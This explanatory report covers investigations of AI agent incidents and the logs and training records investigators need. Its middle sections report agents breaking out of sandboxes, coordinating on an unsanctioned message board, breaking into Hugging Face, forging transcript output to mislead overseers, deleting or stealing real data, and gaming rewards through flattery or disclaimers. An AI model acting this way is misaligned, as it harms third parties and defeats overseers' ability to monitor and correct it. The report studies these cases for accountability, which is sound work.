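It is harder to tell whether the incidents are what they appear to be. A screenshot can't show whether the harness dropped an instruction or a tool returned a false result. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that separating scheming from malfunction is perhaps their most fundamental difficulty, and they accept that limited ability might better explain the database deletions. In one of their examples, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it ran a deletion command on the user's whole D: drive instead of one project folder, destroying years of photographs and client work. A badly formed file path could have caused this without any misaligned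 goal.

### Why reports could rise almost fivefold

The study's best-known result is that the number of incidents the researchers counted rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Statistical tests show that so large a rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but they can't show which term of the identity produced it.

Suppose that in October there are 1 million agent sessions, one in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and users post about 10% of those incidents. That makes 100 incidents and 10 reports. By March there are 3 million sessions, and users post 16% of incidents. The incident rate is still one in 10,000, so there are now 300 incidents and 48 reports. Agents are no more dangerous to use, but there are 4.8 times as many reports because there are three times as many sessions and users are 1.6 times as likely to post about an incident.

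Shaffer Shane and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They compared the rise in incidents with the number of posts that passed the first screening, which grew 1.7-fold, and with negative posts about AI in general, which grew 1.3-fold. Incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6% of the screened posts. Their coefficients imply that incidents rose about 27% a month after controlling for the volume of both kinds of post, compared with 47% without those controls.

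This is good evidence that more talk about AI misbehaviour doesn't explain the whole rise. But the number of agent sessions could have grown much faster than the number of posts about scheming, since many people who write such posts don't run agents. Even if the 1.7-fold growth in posts captures the entire change in people's readiness to report, 2.9-fold growth in agent use would account for the rest of the 4.9-fold rise (1.7 × 2.9 ≈ 4.9).

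Growth on that scale is plausible. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. These are the sessions in which an agent is most likely to reach a live database. If the total number of sessions doubled along with the number of users, and the share of these sessions rose by half, there would be 2 × 1.5 = 3 times as many of these sessions.

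That calculation is rough because it covers one product, combines two different periods and leaves out sessions in which no person took part. But other products were growing too, and OpenClaw, the assistant in Yue's case, was only released in November 2025, so it can't have contributed to most of the first month's count.

People's willingness to report incidents may also have grown faster for agents than for AI in general. An incident counted only if it had a transcript, and users who had seen Yue's screenshots spread in February may have been more inclined to take and post their own. Merging duplicates removes repeats of her story but not reports of other incidents that it might have encouraged people to post.

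The incident rate may still have changed, since new models came out throughout the period and some may have been more likely to overstep. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list greater deployment, heavier use and changes in reporting as alternatives to a greater propensity to scheme, and state that their method can't reliably track changes in propensity. The press and other readers should probably treat the 4.9-fold rise as a reason to measure the incident rate, because the rise itself doesn't measure it.

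### Looking for a denominator

To calculate the rate at which agents wrongly delete data, one needs to know how many times they could have done so. Companies that run agents hold most of this information. Anthropic's study of autonomy comes closest to publishing some of it.

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (individual actions such as running a command) that customers' agents had made through its public API, and had Claude classify each one. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% of all the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

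It would be tempting to treat those 8,000 actions as the opportunities for disaster, but they don't fit the purpose well:

- Most irreversible actions are presumably what the user wanted. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.
- Some damaging deletions may not be among them, because Claude could take a deletion to be reversible if it assumed that a backup existed.
- Anthropic can't group these calls into sessions, so it can't tell whether a thousand deletions came from a thousand tasks or from one.
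- Anthropic also can't reliably separate real use from tests, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls were tests.

Dividing the 698 incidents by any of these numbers would be meaningless, because the count covers many companies' models and includes only incidents that people posted about on X.

Claude Code's data is better in one respect, because Anthropic can follow a whole session from start to finish. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it for around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. This complicates the identity, because the incident rate depends on the model, harness and user together. The same model could destroy more data as users gain experience and stop checking every command. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which may prevent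 some of the damage.

To estimate how often agents destroy data, it would help to know how many sessions gave an agent the access to delete data that someone wanted to keep. It would also help to know how many deletion commands agents issued in those sessions and how many of them the users had intended. Nobody appears to have published those figures.

### METR's list of deliberate acts

A collection can also have strict criteria for what it includes. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, maintains a list of cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contained 44 cases in mid-2026. They come from work on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root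 cause investigations* gives the same number for that report, so the list doesn't seem to have grown much since the report.

METR scores each case on two scales, overreach and deception. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or getting around a safeguard. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier.

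Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases, but a case in which the agent had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to make the list. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

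The list shows how much the source of a collection can determine its contents:

| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations of models | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, which document new models | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR chose its own 18 cases from more than 100 instances of cheating because they seemed the most interesting on a quick review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview accounts for 13 of the 44 cases, more than any other model in the public documents. That doesn't show that it behaved worst, because Anthropic described its models' misbehaviour in enough detail for METR to use, and a company that published nothing would have had fewer cases in the collection.

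METR's list excludes honest mistakes, so it can't show much about carelessness. By Sottiaux's account, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted home folders by accident, which wouldn't qualify however much data was lost. An agent that had learned not to check before deleting would usually be missing from the list too, because it would leave no sign that it knew it was doing anything wrong. If its mistakes were spectacular enough, it would also be over-represented on X.

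### What collections do well

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator. Nobody can verify every report, and many of the symptoms would have appeared without the drug. Regulators still value the reports because a cluster of unusual ones can reveal a problem that clinical trials missed.

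The comparison with drug side-effect reports works well for spotting problems but less well for measuring them. Drug regulators can compare the number of reports with the number of prescriptions, and can test a suspicion in a controlled study. A medicine also stays much the same from month to month, while an agent's model and instructions may change.

A collection of reports can prove that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, and a single well-documented case is enough to do so. In one incident reported on X, an agent recognised that it was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them. In another, OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in a read-only sandbox, then escalated its permissions and wrote a file anyway. If the screenshots are genuine, this sort of behaviour is not just a product of contrived experiments. Establishing that it happens doesn't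 require knowing how many times agents were run in total.

Collections can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several cases in which a model in ordinary use wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, and adjusted its answers accordingly. They call this false situational awareness and suggest testing whether it makes models less inhibited. Their examples involve chat rather than lost data, but the idea is similar to OpenAI's suggestion that careless models may be mistaking real systems for toy ones.

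The researchers also noticed that coding agents repeatedly pushed code to live systems after users had forbidden it. They propose that specialised training might give a coding model an implicit goal of producing code, which persists when someone tells it to stop. The collection of reports suggested this hypothesis about training, and a comparison of models could test it. If it is correct, a model trained heavily on coding should break such a ban more often than a similar model without that training, in the same harness and with the same instructions. More screenshots could not replace that comparison, because the people who post them almost never have both models.

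## What has been established where full records existed?

People who post about a deletion usually have only what was on their screen. A developer investigating its own agents may have every command, the reasoning before it, and sometimes data from the model's training runs. A few investigations from 2025 and 2026 used such records. Most concern break-ins, cheating or odd ways of speaking rather than lost data, but they show how far fuller records can help investigators trace behaviour to a cause in training.

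### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent is told about a weakness in a program and has to use it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet.

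According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, the agents shared a server from which they installed software packages. They began leaving messages for one another on it and found a way to reach the internet through it. They then got into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, using credentials that other people had left exposed online.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

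The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's commands and unedited reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. They could trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow an idea from its first appearance to its use in the attack. To test how complete the records were, they looked for the commands that had sent 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

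Some of the record was false because the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found forgeries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small, obvious tests, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. An investigator who relies on an agent's log therefore needs to know whether the agent could have altered it.

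Three people had six days to review over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, apart from cases it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

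OpenAI had some of this evidence before understanding what it meant. Staff traced a monitoring tool's alert on 27 June to agents using the server as an improvised message board, and decided that they did not need to stop the test.

### What the agents wanted

METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals and label each agent's apparent reason or reasons for joining.

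| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

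OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concludes that they seemed more interested in how the scorer worked, partly because of a mistaken belief about it. Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

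Someone with only a list of the agents' commands would probably have concluded that they broke in to steal the answers. The agents' reasoning and messages show that a mistaken belief was behind much of the effort, and that many agents knew they were overstepping. One wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

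METR could often tell what an agent had noticed before it acted, because it had the kind of evidence that the PocketOS account lacks. Even so, METR calls its answers preliminary.

### How much depended on the test

The agents' task and harness seem to have mattered a great deal. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness.

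Agents that OpenAI let reason longer were also more likely to find and use the board. This could be because they had more time to look, or because they ran out of legitimate approaches first.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of a released product instead of the simpler set-up used for research. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and nobody outside the company has reported repeating the comparison. If the result is right, a habit learned in training can't fully explain the break-in, because the harness and instructions largely determined whether the model acted on it.

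### What OpenAI found in its training runs

OpenAI also searched the training runs behind the models for earlier signs of the same behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and comparing the outputs. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, copied the program exactly and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its tools could not set the time. It discovered that its browser had full control of the computer, used that to change the time, and was also rewarded.

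Tasks like the second can be particularly effective at teaching a model to overstep. Only overstepping can succeed on them, so it gets all of the positive reinforcement. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task with no legitimate solution. Seven stay within bounds and score 0, while one breaks a limit and scores 1. GRPO subtracts the average score, 0.125, from each attempt's score. Before the usual rescaling, the attempt that broke the limit therefore gets a weight of +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125.

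OpenAI reports that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one training run that contributed to the internal model. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious ones, such as those sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began when the model extended what it had learned from a tool for legitimate teamwork. The model had also trained during a period when agents were already using an unintended message board.

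This is much better evidence about training than a viral report can supply. The behaviour occurred in training, earned rewards there and became more common. But that doesn't show that the rewards caused the increase. As the model became more capable, it may have found ways to cheat that it had previously missed. OpenAI was also training it to be persistent, and a persistent model will spend longer on a broken task whether or not training has rewarded it for cheating. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to repeat part of the training with the broken tasks fixed or removed, and it reports no such test.

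Outsiders can't check this part of the account. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed that independent investigators try to trace misbehaviour to specific reinforcement-learning runs and examine whether it emerged suddenly. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. It also could not run the internal model, because OpenAI had cut off access to the weights.

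Logs of the incident settled most of the events and some of the motives, but on their own would have revealed little about training. Logs of the training runs made one explanation considerably more likely. Neither kind of log could replace a comparison between models trained with and without the suspect tasks.

### What replays changed at Anthropic

Anthropic had an advantage over METR because it could still run its models. It examined incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

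In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 destroyed real data. It mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were similar, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real, but it also assumed that the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. Someone who read the transcript and missed that assumption might conclude that the model knowingly harmed an outside company.

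When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. This suggests that mistakenly assuming the attack was authorised was an important cause. That doesn't excuse the model, which could have checked before deleting anything, and Anthropic calls its behaviour reckless.

In another case, replays led Anthropic to correct its account in the opposite direction. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later edited the transcript to make the signs of the real internet clearer and ran the model again from that point. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but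 its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool outputs without the rest of the conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from real systems. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and admits that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own words. This matters for OpenAI's suggestion that careless models may mistake real systems for toy ones. We can't tell from the words alone whether a trace that reads "this is only a sandbox" records a sincere mistake or a convenient excuse.

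A third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model, it continued the attack in most of the other runs, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance rather than through good judgement. Even an incident that ends well can be unrepresentative of how a model usually behaves.

Anthropic then looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training, but could not identify a single root cause. It found examples in reinforcement-learning transcripts, but they did not become more frequent over training, so Anthropic infers that its training environments do not directly encourage the habit. That inference is reasonable, though a habit present when reinforcement learning began could also remain steady if nothing discouraged it. The finding also concerns how the model reasons about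 evidence, so it doesn't rule out that training rewarded recklessness.

Outsiders may become able to check more of this work. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement that gives METR access to other transcripts and to its employees for an initial eight weeks. A second look can help, since Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident from January 2026 that the company found only while preparing material for METR.

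### Flattery and goblins

OpenAI linked a model's behaviour to changes in its rewards in two cases, neither of which involved agents. In the better known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations might sometimes have made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

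Comparing the old and new versions gives good evidence that the update made the model more flattering. It can't show which change was responsible, because OpenAI released the changes together. Outsiders could see the flattery but could not examine the training rewards. OpenAI had full access to its own training, but it described how the changes may have combined without measuring how much each contributed.

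OpenAI's models had started mentioning goblins and similar creatures when nobody had asked about them. In 2026, the company traced this habit largely to a reward it had used to train an optional "nerdy" personality. The reward happened to favour answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit then appeared in answers outside that personality.

The goblin case gives some support to the least certain step in the learned-carelessness hypothesis, that a habit can spread beyond the conditions in which training rewarded it. But mentions of goblins are unusually easy to trace. An investigator can count the word in a huge number of answers and check whether a reward favours those that include it. Careless deletions are harder to count because the investigator must also know which files the user wanted to keep. Training may also correct careless deletion more readily, because deleting the wrong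 file often stops a model from completing its task, while mentioning a goblin rarely does.

### Training a model on flawed tasks

Anthropic's closest evidence to a causal experiment concerns reward hacking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that flaws in the company's training environments, meaning tasks that a model can pass by cheating, or only by cheating, contributed at least partly to its incidents. In April, the company began a month-long freeze on changes, during which it found various problems, including broken tasks and misconfiguration, in over 10% of the environments it was using.

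To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model comparable to its Opus models on 80 real environments. Models had cheated in some of them during earlier training, and reviewers had found that the others could be cheated. In simulated scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents, the trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

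This comparison is much more informative than one between two products because it uses the same model before and after training. One other possible explanation is that some of the change came from additional reinforcement learning of any kind. Training another copy for just as long on sound environments would test this. *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the study of reward hacking in coding, made a similar comparison and found that ordinary coding practice had little effect.

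The experiment also used a more extreme mix of environments than real training does. Every environment had a known flaw, while Anthropic flagged over 10% of those in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. Another language model supplied the results of every command, so the trained model may have behaved differently than it would on real computers. Anthropic ran the experiment, and it has a stake in the conclusion that its spending on quality control prevented worse incidents. The company does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause of misbehaviour, or even of its own incidents.

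An earlier episode shows how saved checkpoints can narrow the search for a behavior's cause. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning, Claude Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, a habit it seemed to have picked up from environments that did mention one. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had acquired these habits, and changed the environments before continuing. The habits had therefore arisen within those three days of training, although many environments could have contributed in that time.

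Agents can pick up bad habits outside reinforcement learning. Anthropic considered two explanations for harmful behaviour that earlier Claude models had shown as agents in staged tests. Either later training had accidentally rewarded it, or it came from pretraining and later training had failed to discourage it. The company now believes the second explanation is largely right. When it trained Claude 4, most of its alignment training used ordinary chat.

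For deletions, the two explanations suggest different remedies. If training in sandboxes makes a model careless, the developer should change what training rewards. If the model starts out with no tendency to check before deleting, removing bad rewards won't create one, and the developer needs to train the model to check.

### Training and tests aimed at destruction

The closest published evidence on destruction itself comes from the Codex models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI trained with the simulated user described in the opening section. Scores on OpenAI's test for avoiding destructive actions rose from about two-thirds for GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, to nearly nine-tenths for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

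This trend fits the idea that suitable training makes agents more careful, but later Codex models also differed from earlier ones in many other respects. A more capable model may avoid destroying data simply because it understands a repository better. To isolate the effect of the simulated user, OpenAI would need to compare two copies of one model that differed only in whether their training included it. OpenAI also wrote the test, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the results.

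Developers choose test cases that tempt a model to destroy data, so a score of 90% also doesn't mean that the model destroys data in 10% of ordinary sessions. Progress on these tests is sometimes lost in the next model. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor at avoiding overwrites, although OpenAI had trained it to protect users' data.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a test that covers a wider range of harmful acts. It imitates the Mythos 5 incident, using a task that cannot be solved within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The comparison is again between different models, and Anthropic is unsure how well the results carry over to real systems. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

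When Anthropic added more alignment environments to reinforcement learning, its models showed less biased reasoning on a test not used in their training. Anthropic thinks this change may explain some of the improvement in its newer models. The result is evidence that the choice of training environments can affect how a model treats signs that its surroundings are real, which an agent needs to judge correctly before it deletes anything.

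### Learned carelessness after these investigations

These cases make part of the learned-carelessness hypothesis more plausible. Reinforcement learning can reward an agent for breaking limits, and training on flawed tasks can make a model more likely to do harm in simulations of other situations. Codex's training suggests that developers consider destructive habits common enough to train against.

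But OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigations mostly point to tasks that a model can pass by cheating, or can't pass honestly. The original hypothesis described a somewhat different fault, which was training in disposable sandboxes where destruction has no consequences. A model would have little reason to overstep in such a sandbox if the task were sound, but a broken task would reward overstepping even if the environment kept a permanent record of the damage, unless that damage lowered the score. For deletions, the most worrying training task may therefore be one that an agent can finish only by removing something it should have kept.

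If this is right, repairing broken tasks should reduce destructive behaviour even if developers keep resetting every sandbox. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of deletions with and without such repairs. The studies of cheating make the prediction reasonable, but an agent that cheats to pass a test and one that deletes a folder without checking it first may have quite different weaknesses.

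None of this identifies the cause of a particular viral incident. The agents at Hugging Face mostly ran on a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, and OpenAI had given them hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. Lemkin's agent was building an ordinary application, and Grigorev's was cleaning up cloud resources with his approval. Gupta was using Google's agent, and OpenAI's training runs don't show what Google rewarded.

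No one has shown that the incident Anthropic missed in its first search explains the PocketOS deletion, although it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Crane named. That version broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. It was running in a hacking exercise rather than in Cursor, and it had no customer's database to maintain. Anthropic has not yet investigated the incident in as much depth as the others. Even if it traced the break-in to a particular training environment, someone would still have to show that the finished model kept the habit and that the habit led it to delete Crane's volume.

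## What records would an investigator need?

OpenAI and Anthropic could look for causes in training because they had training records and logs of the incidents. Someone investigating a business's lost database would need both kinds of record, and would have to collect them from several companies, some of which may already have deleted their copies.

### Logs, system documentation and tools

Ezell and colleagues list records to go with their three groups of causes (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors). They separate the records that belong in an incident report from those that companies should keep in case an investigator asks for them.

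| Kind of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and runtime settings that aren't sensitive | Training methods and data, test results and change logs, with secure access to the system in serious cases |
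| Tool information | Each tool's version, what it lets the agent do, its instructions and its access requirements | What the agent tried to do with it, what it returned, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Different parts of an activity log help identify different causes. The user's prompts show contextual factors, such as a vague request, and the harness's own logs show faults in the system. Reasoning traces and the agent's actions can help identify causes in all three groups.

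Logging each component separately matters because a fault often occurs between two of them. In the invented case of the test database, the tool's log would include that morning's customer orders, but the model's input would not. An investigator with both records could see that the harness had cut the list, while one with only the model's input might blame the tool.

Investigators need to know the system's exact version to reconstruct an event, and it also lets them group incidents that involve the same system. A change log can show whether a problem began with an update. When documents aren't enough, Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could work with the model on the developer's premises or through a special interface.

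Tool records would be particularly useful for investigating deletions. They could show whether a user carelessly gave the agent a password or the agent exceeded its access by using one it found in an unrelated file. Ezell and colleagues also recommend linking to archived copies of a tool's documentation. Railway has changed how its API deletes volumes since the PocketOS incident, so an investigator who read only the current documentation could misjudge what the agent or Crane should have known.

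Without these records, even a well-publicised fault can remain unexplained. In 2025 security researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's assistant Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Similarly, outsiders cannot tell whether the agent in the PocketOS case recognised that the data was live.

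When Toyota drivers in the US reported that their cars had accelerated on their own, investigators could use event recorders to check whether the drivers had braked, but they needed access to the software to test claims that it was at fault. In 2010 the road safety agency NHTSA examined the recorders of 58 vehicles. Drivers often said they had been braking, but more than half of the recorders had registered no braking, which suggested that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. NASA engineers studied the electronics for NHTSA and found no fault that would explain the large bursts of acceleration, though they cautioned that this did not prove there was none. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert who had examined the source code testified that flaws in it could have opened the throttle.

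### Records of training

Claims about an agent's training also require the developer's internal records. Ezell and colleagues ask for some of these, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigations suggest that an investigator would need more to attribute a deletion to training. The table marks these additional records as inferences.

| Training record | Basis | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Description of training data and methods | Ezell and colleagues | Which kinds of training the model had |
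| Change log between versions | Ezell and colleagues | What changed before the behaviour appeared |
| Dated checkpoints | Inference | When in training the behaviour appeared |
| Descriptions of training environments | Inference | Whether deleted data stayed deleted, and whether an agent could finish the task honestly |
| Scoring rules, including any penalty for destruction | Inference | Whether a deletion raised the score, lowered it or made no difference |
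| Samples of training attempts, with scores | Inference | How often agents deleted things in practice, and whether training reinforced it |

Checkpoints are most useful alongside a record of which environments the developer used on each date. Suppose a training run lasts 60 days and the developer saves a checkpoint every three days. If the behaviour persists once it appears, an investigator could find the three days in which it began by testing about five checkpoints, each time halving the period left to search. The record would then show which environments were in use during those three days and so might have caused the behaviour.

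The description of an environment should include whether the software resets it after each attempt and whether the agent needs the same files later in an attempt. If the agent needs them, deleting them could make it fail even though the environment is reset afterward. The description should also record whether the agent's instructions called the setting a sandbox, because a model that learned to delete freely only when told it was in a sandbox might be careful elsewhere.

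An investigator would want the scoring rules themselves, because an accurate summary can still mislead. For example, a developer could truthfully say that it penalises destructive actions even if the penalty applies only to destroying a user's edits in the project folder.

Training attempts show what the rules did in practice. For a method such as GRPO, the investigator needs the score of every attempt at a task. If an attempt deleted a folder and still succeeded, training would reinforce it strongly when the other attempts failed, but not at all when they succeeded too. The investigator could not tell which had happened from a record of that attempt alone.

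The sample also has to be large and random. If agents delete something they shouldn't in one attempt in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no examples (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). With 3,000 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. A developer could honestly share a few dozen ordinary attempts that include no examples of the behaviour under investigation.

### Who has the records, and for how long

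At PocketOS, Crane had his project rules and the file containing the token, Cursor had the harness, Railway had the request that deleted the volume, and Anthropic had the training records. The table lists who would probably hold each record in a similar case. One company may fill several roles, as Anthropic does when someone uses its model in Claude Code.

| Record | Likely holder | Usual retention | Question it answers |
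|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request, approvals and local settings | User, sometimes also the harness maker | Until the user or the software deletes them | Did anyone ask for the deletion or allow it? |
| System prompt, harness version and summaries made by compaction | Harness maker | Depends on the company and the user's settings | Did the harness remove an instruction or mislead the model? |
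| Complete model input and output, including reasoning | Model developer, sometimes also the harness maker | At Anthropic in May 2025, 30 days by default; potentially nothing under a zero-retention contract | What information did the model have when it acted? |
| API requests, credential permissions and backup records | Cloud host | Depends on the host and the customer's plan | Which command ran, and what let it succeed? |
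| Exact model version and server configuration | Model developer or the company running the model | Depends on the company | Did the expected model run correctly? |
| Checkpoints, environments, scoring rules and training attempts | Model developer | Mostly the developer's choice | Did training make the deletion more likely? |

In May 2025, Ezell and colleagues checked AI companies' terms for how long they keep model inputs and outputs. At the time, Anthropic kept a business customer's inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which they stored no data by default unless the law required it. Companies can change these terms, so anyone who has lost data would need to check the contract that applied on the day of the loss.

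If records are kept for only 30 days, they can easily be deleted before anyone knows which ones matter. Under that limit, a log of the PocketOS session from 24 April would have been deleted by 24 May unless someone had asked the company to keep it. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026, which came to light months later. That incident happened in Anthropic's own tests, but the log of a customer's session from the same week might have been deleted by then.

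Under a zero-retention agreement, an investigator may have to rely on copies kept by the user or the harness maker. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that restricting who qualifies for these agreements could reduce some incidents, such as misuse. But a bank or hospital that qualifies because it handles confidential data may also have the most to lose from a deletion.

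For other customers, they propose keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation becomes necessary. Companies could keep logs longer when an agent has risky tools, such as write access to a production database, even if nobody has reported a problem. A user who loses data can save the local session, note its identifier and ask each company to preserve its records. In 2025, OpenAI's feedback form accepted a conversation's identifier, which let the company find the matching logs.

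### What reporting laws require

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on reporting AI incidents. As of December 2026, these laws would rarely require a report when an ordinary business lost a database.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the same article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Sharing of information on serious incidents*, a provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

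Sources give different start dates for this duty. That copy of the Act gives 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the core rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. It did not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reporting too. The bank's reading makes practical sense because the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk.

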